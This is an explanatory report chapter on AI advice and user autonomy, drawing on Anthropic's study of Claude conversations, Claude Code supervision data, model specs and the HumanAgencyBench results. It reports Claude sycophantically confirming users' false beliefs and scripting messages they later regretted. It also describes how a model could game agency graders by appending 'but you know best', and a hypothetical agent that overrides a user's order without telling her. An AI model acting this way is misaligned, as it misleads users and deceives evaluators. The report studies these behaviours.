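The bank and hospital studies each covered one kind of decision, but people ask chatbots about everything from a spreadsheet formula to whether to leave a marriage. Chatbot companies keep records of these conversations for a time, and the records show how people seek advice when no researcher has set them a task.

### A week of conversations with Claude

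Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for any that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product.

In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the wildlife. Or, if she is short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment and submit text that doesn't express her position.

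The researchers used AI models to rate the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps control counts as mild. A user who hands over some significant decisions counts as moderate, and one who hands over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

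| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are uncertain. When the researchers checked Opus against human raters, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but that level of agreement is possible even if Opus rated many moderate conversations as severe. For actions, moderate conversations are about 50 times as common as severe ones, so misrating 2 in every 100 moderate conversations as severe could account for the entire severe rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

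Conversations that might distort beliefs tended to escalate. A user would suggest, for instance, that colleagues were spying on him, Claude would agree emphatically, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would build a larger theory on the answer. Claude seldom invented the false claim itself. In conversations about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict. In conversations about actions, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours first.

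Sabour and colleagues gave their advisers a hidden objective. In the Claude conversations, users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. Users rarely pushed back, though they did so more often over actions than over value judgements.

### Potential for harm and signs of harm

All these rates measure potential for harm. The researchers usually couldn't tell what people valued or what they did afterwards, so they counted conversations in which distortion could easily happen. They compare these conversations to a visit to the doctor, which has the same kind of potential even if the doctor serves the patient well, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Futurism presented this potential as actual distortion when it reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion".

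The severity of an action rating also reflects how much a person delegates, which is different from how bad the outcome is. An investor's conversation might be rated severe if she gladly lets Claude choose her funds, plan her meals and word her emails, although on Frankfurt's account those decisions could still be her own. Another investor might ask a single question, make the final decision herself and lose half her savings by acting on the answer, yet her conversation might be rated mild.

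Sharma and colleagues found some signs of actual distortion. In 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, often saying something like "you've opened my eyes". Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018 percent (about 270), users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted. These were roughly 10 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs and 2 percent of those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, respectively.

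The researchers think the true rates are higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. That is likely, but some of the cases they found may be mistakes. Regret is also ambiguous. Many of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a person may disown a message because it failed. Cases where users regretted a message as soon as they sent it, or said "it wasn't me", are better evidence that it didn't express what they wanted to say.

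It's also unclear how many people have the risky conversations, because the researchers examined conversations one at a time. If every user had 30 conversations a month and ran the same risk in each, about 2 percent of users would have a conversation with severe potential for distorted beliefs in any month. If a small group of heavy users accounts for most of these conversations, far fewer people are affected, but each of them is affected much more often.

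They also recorded four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely. At the severe level, about 1 in 300 conversations showed a user in a vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis, and 1 in 1,200 showed strong emotional attachment to Claude. About 1 in 2,500 showed a user who seemed unable to manage daily life without Claude, and 1 in 3,900 showed one who treated it as a supreme authority, in some cases addressing it as "Master".

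Conversations with more severe factors more often had potential for distortion, and that potential more often seemed to have had some effect. Vulnerable people may well be easier to mislead. But the same model rated both the factors and the distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have raised all its ratings. The authority ratings also contained clear errors, such as counting conversations in which the user had ordered Claude to call *him* "Master".

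### Money, the trend over time and the thumbs-up button

Potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of them according to the paper, and in about 9.5 percent according to the chart in Anthropic's summary. The share was about 5 or 6 percent for health and for society and culture, about 1.2 percent for business and finance, and close to zero for software.

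About 26 percent of conversations touched on business or finance, so even the low rate of 1.2 percent implies about 4,700 risky conversations in the week's sample. The category also includes requests that are unlikely to weaken a user's control over her life, such as formatting a sales report, so the rate among people asking what to do with their pensions could be well above 1.2 percent.

To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer than unrated ones. The sample included more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't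 explain the whole increase.

The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, and a change in the model alone should have shown up at once. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. A better model could also raise the risky share without any increase in risky conversations, by reducing other complaints. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about basic failures. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the risky share rises from 3 percent to 4.3 percent.

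Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. This held whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the pattern was similar across topics. People may do this because they enjoy being agreed with, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but that is almost true by definition, since the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret.

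### How programmers supervise an agent

In those conversations Claude was mostly an adviser. Claude Code, the agent that the 50 analysts used, is closer to a delegate because it edits files and runs programs itself. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how supervision differs with users' experience.

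New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

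The Decoder is more sceptical, pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that mix also holds for experienced users, they step in to inform or correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100.

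Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by saying no, so she has less need to interrupt. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refused, so it's unclear whether experienced users block more or fewer bad actions than beginners. The data do show that switching to automatic approval doesn't mean people stop supervising altogether.

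Approving every step may also be weaker supervision than it sounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If so, an investor whose agent asks her to confirm 40 small trades a day might pay little attention to the one that matters. The study suggests allowing low-risk actions without approval, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely.

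Supervision can also start before the agent does anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing coding agents when they configure them and plan the work. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls this steering, and distinguishes it from watching the agent at work and from auditing its actions afterwards. An investor could steer by keeping the money for her roof in an account the agent can't reach, which would protect that money even when she wasn't watching.

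Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. This returns a decision to the user, at least formally, but how much control they gain depends on whether the agent describes the options fairly, as the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study unknowingly demonstrated.

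Programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes, but an investor may have to pay much more to buy back what an agent has sold, so loose supervision may be more dangerous for investors. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible. A model rated one group of these actions, cryptocurrency trades made for profit, 7.7 out of 10 for independence from human instructions but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

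### What people say about their own reliance

Company records leave out people who don't use AI and seldom show what users think of their own habits. Surveys can cover both. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey in which just over half of the British investors had used AI to get investment information. That could mean asking what an index fund is or asking which one to buy, so the figure is weak evidence of how many let AI make the decision.

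*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

Trust in the AI may have made people think less. Or people who checked its work carefully may have found mistakes and lost confidence in it. Thinking less can also be sensible, as with a routine email. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to see the work itself, including the mistakes people caught or missed.

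Survey questions are least reliable when they are about how much AI has influenced someone. To answer accurately, an investor would have to know which fund she would have bought without the advice, which she cannot observe. She can also report only the influence she noticed. Most of the analysts who followed a recommendation chosen by coin flip did not mention the agent when explaining their choices, and the Claude users who adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

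People can report other things more reliably, such as how often they open a chatbot, whether they feel rushed, and whether they are content to rely on it. For example, an investor may say she wishes she used her app less, which researchers couldn't learn from her account records. Her answer is evidence about whether she endorses her own reliance, even if she misjudges how much the app has changed her portfolio.

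### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents deal with the user's right to decide. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

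In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI had already instructed models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. In March 2026, OpenAI gave human autonomy as a reason for having models follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than decide for themselves which instructions to obey.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new guidance on users who might regret what they are asking for, such as someone who wants to send an angry email. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

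Suppose an investor tells ChatGPT to draft an order to sell all her shares after a bad day in the markets. If she has mentioned that she won't need the money for 20 years, the model could remind her of that and ask whether she still wants to sell. If she does, it should write the order. A model that drafted a smaller sale without telling her, because it predicted she would be grateful next year, would break the rule even if the prediction was right.

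Cases are harder when helping people think conflicts with giving them what they asked for. An investor might write, "I've read enough. Just tell me which of these two funds to buy." Responding with a list of questions about her goals would ignore her clear request, but a one-word answer would give her no reasons to weigh. The Spec's guidance on supporting agency consists of defaults, and users can ask for something else, so the model should presumably give her a plain answer. It could name a fund and add one sentence on what would change its recommendation.

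Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one in practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example is open to this criticism because most people can agree that a pause before sending it is harmless, but the Spec also has to cover users who would find a pause patronising.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then fix it as the user asked. The constitution also tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its own views.

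Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should simply provide it. If she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. This is close to Frankfurt's view that people can be content to depend on something. It also requires Claude to guess what a person would think on reflection, which is difficult from a two-line request.

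Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to shape character. An investor who wants a plain answer would often get the same reply under either approach.

### Whether models follow the rules

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

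Ordinary training may not be enough to change this. Developers often train a chatbot to give replies that score well on a preference model, which rates replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement and generated up to 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest did little to change how often Claude took over the user's judgement.

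In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from five developers on six behaviours that they think support human agency. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting for faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
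| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual priority | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

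Average scores for deferring important decisions varied widely by developer: Anthropic's models scored 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Anthropic's models supported user agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent.

Newer models weren't always better. Several of the newest models tested, including GPT-5, scored between 62 and 81 percent on asking clarifying questions, whereas 12 older models scored below 10 percent. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent and its later Claude 4 models only 12 to 24 percent. Since the earlier models did well, a lack of ability can't explain the Claude 4 models' low scores. All 25 models are now more than a year old, so their scores may not apply to the chatbots people use today.

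People also disagree about what counts as a good reply. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The grading model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, so it reflected the general view better than most individuals did.

People might disagree about how the test of important decisions should be scored. Each message asks the model to make a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, and says that the user will act on the answer. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something, which lowered their scores. Yet users can still reject a recommendation, and people can reasonably decide to defer. An adviser who always refused to recommend anything would be little help to someone who had already thought hard about both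 options.

The test of avoiding value manipulation raises the opposite problem. Its messages describe users who must give up something, such as money, to satisfy an odd priority, such as a strong attachment to palindromes. For example, an investor might want only funds with palindromic names, even if they charge higher fees. A model that steered her towards a cheaper fund would score badly, and it should if it ignored her wish. But a friend would at least mention the higher fee, and OpenAI's guidance allows a model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked.

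Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as targets, and they call for randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people. Each test consists of a single message and reply, so it can't show whether a user thinks for herself after months of advice. Sharma and colleagues found that their grading model sometimes rated identical advice differently because one reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with such a grader could learn to do better on tests like these by adding those words to every recommendation, and investors would probably still buy what it recommended.
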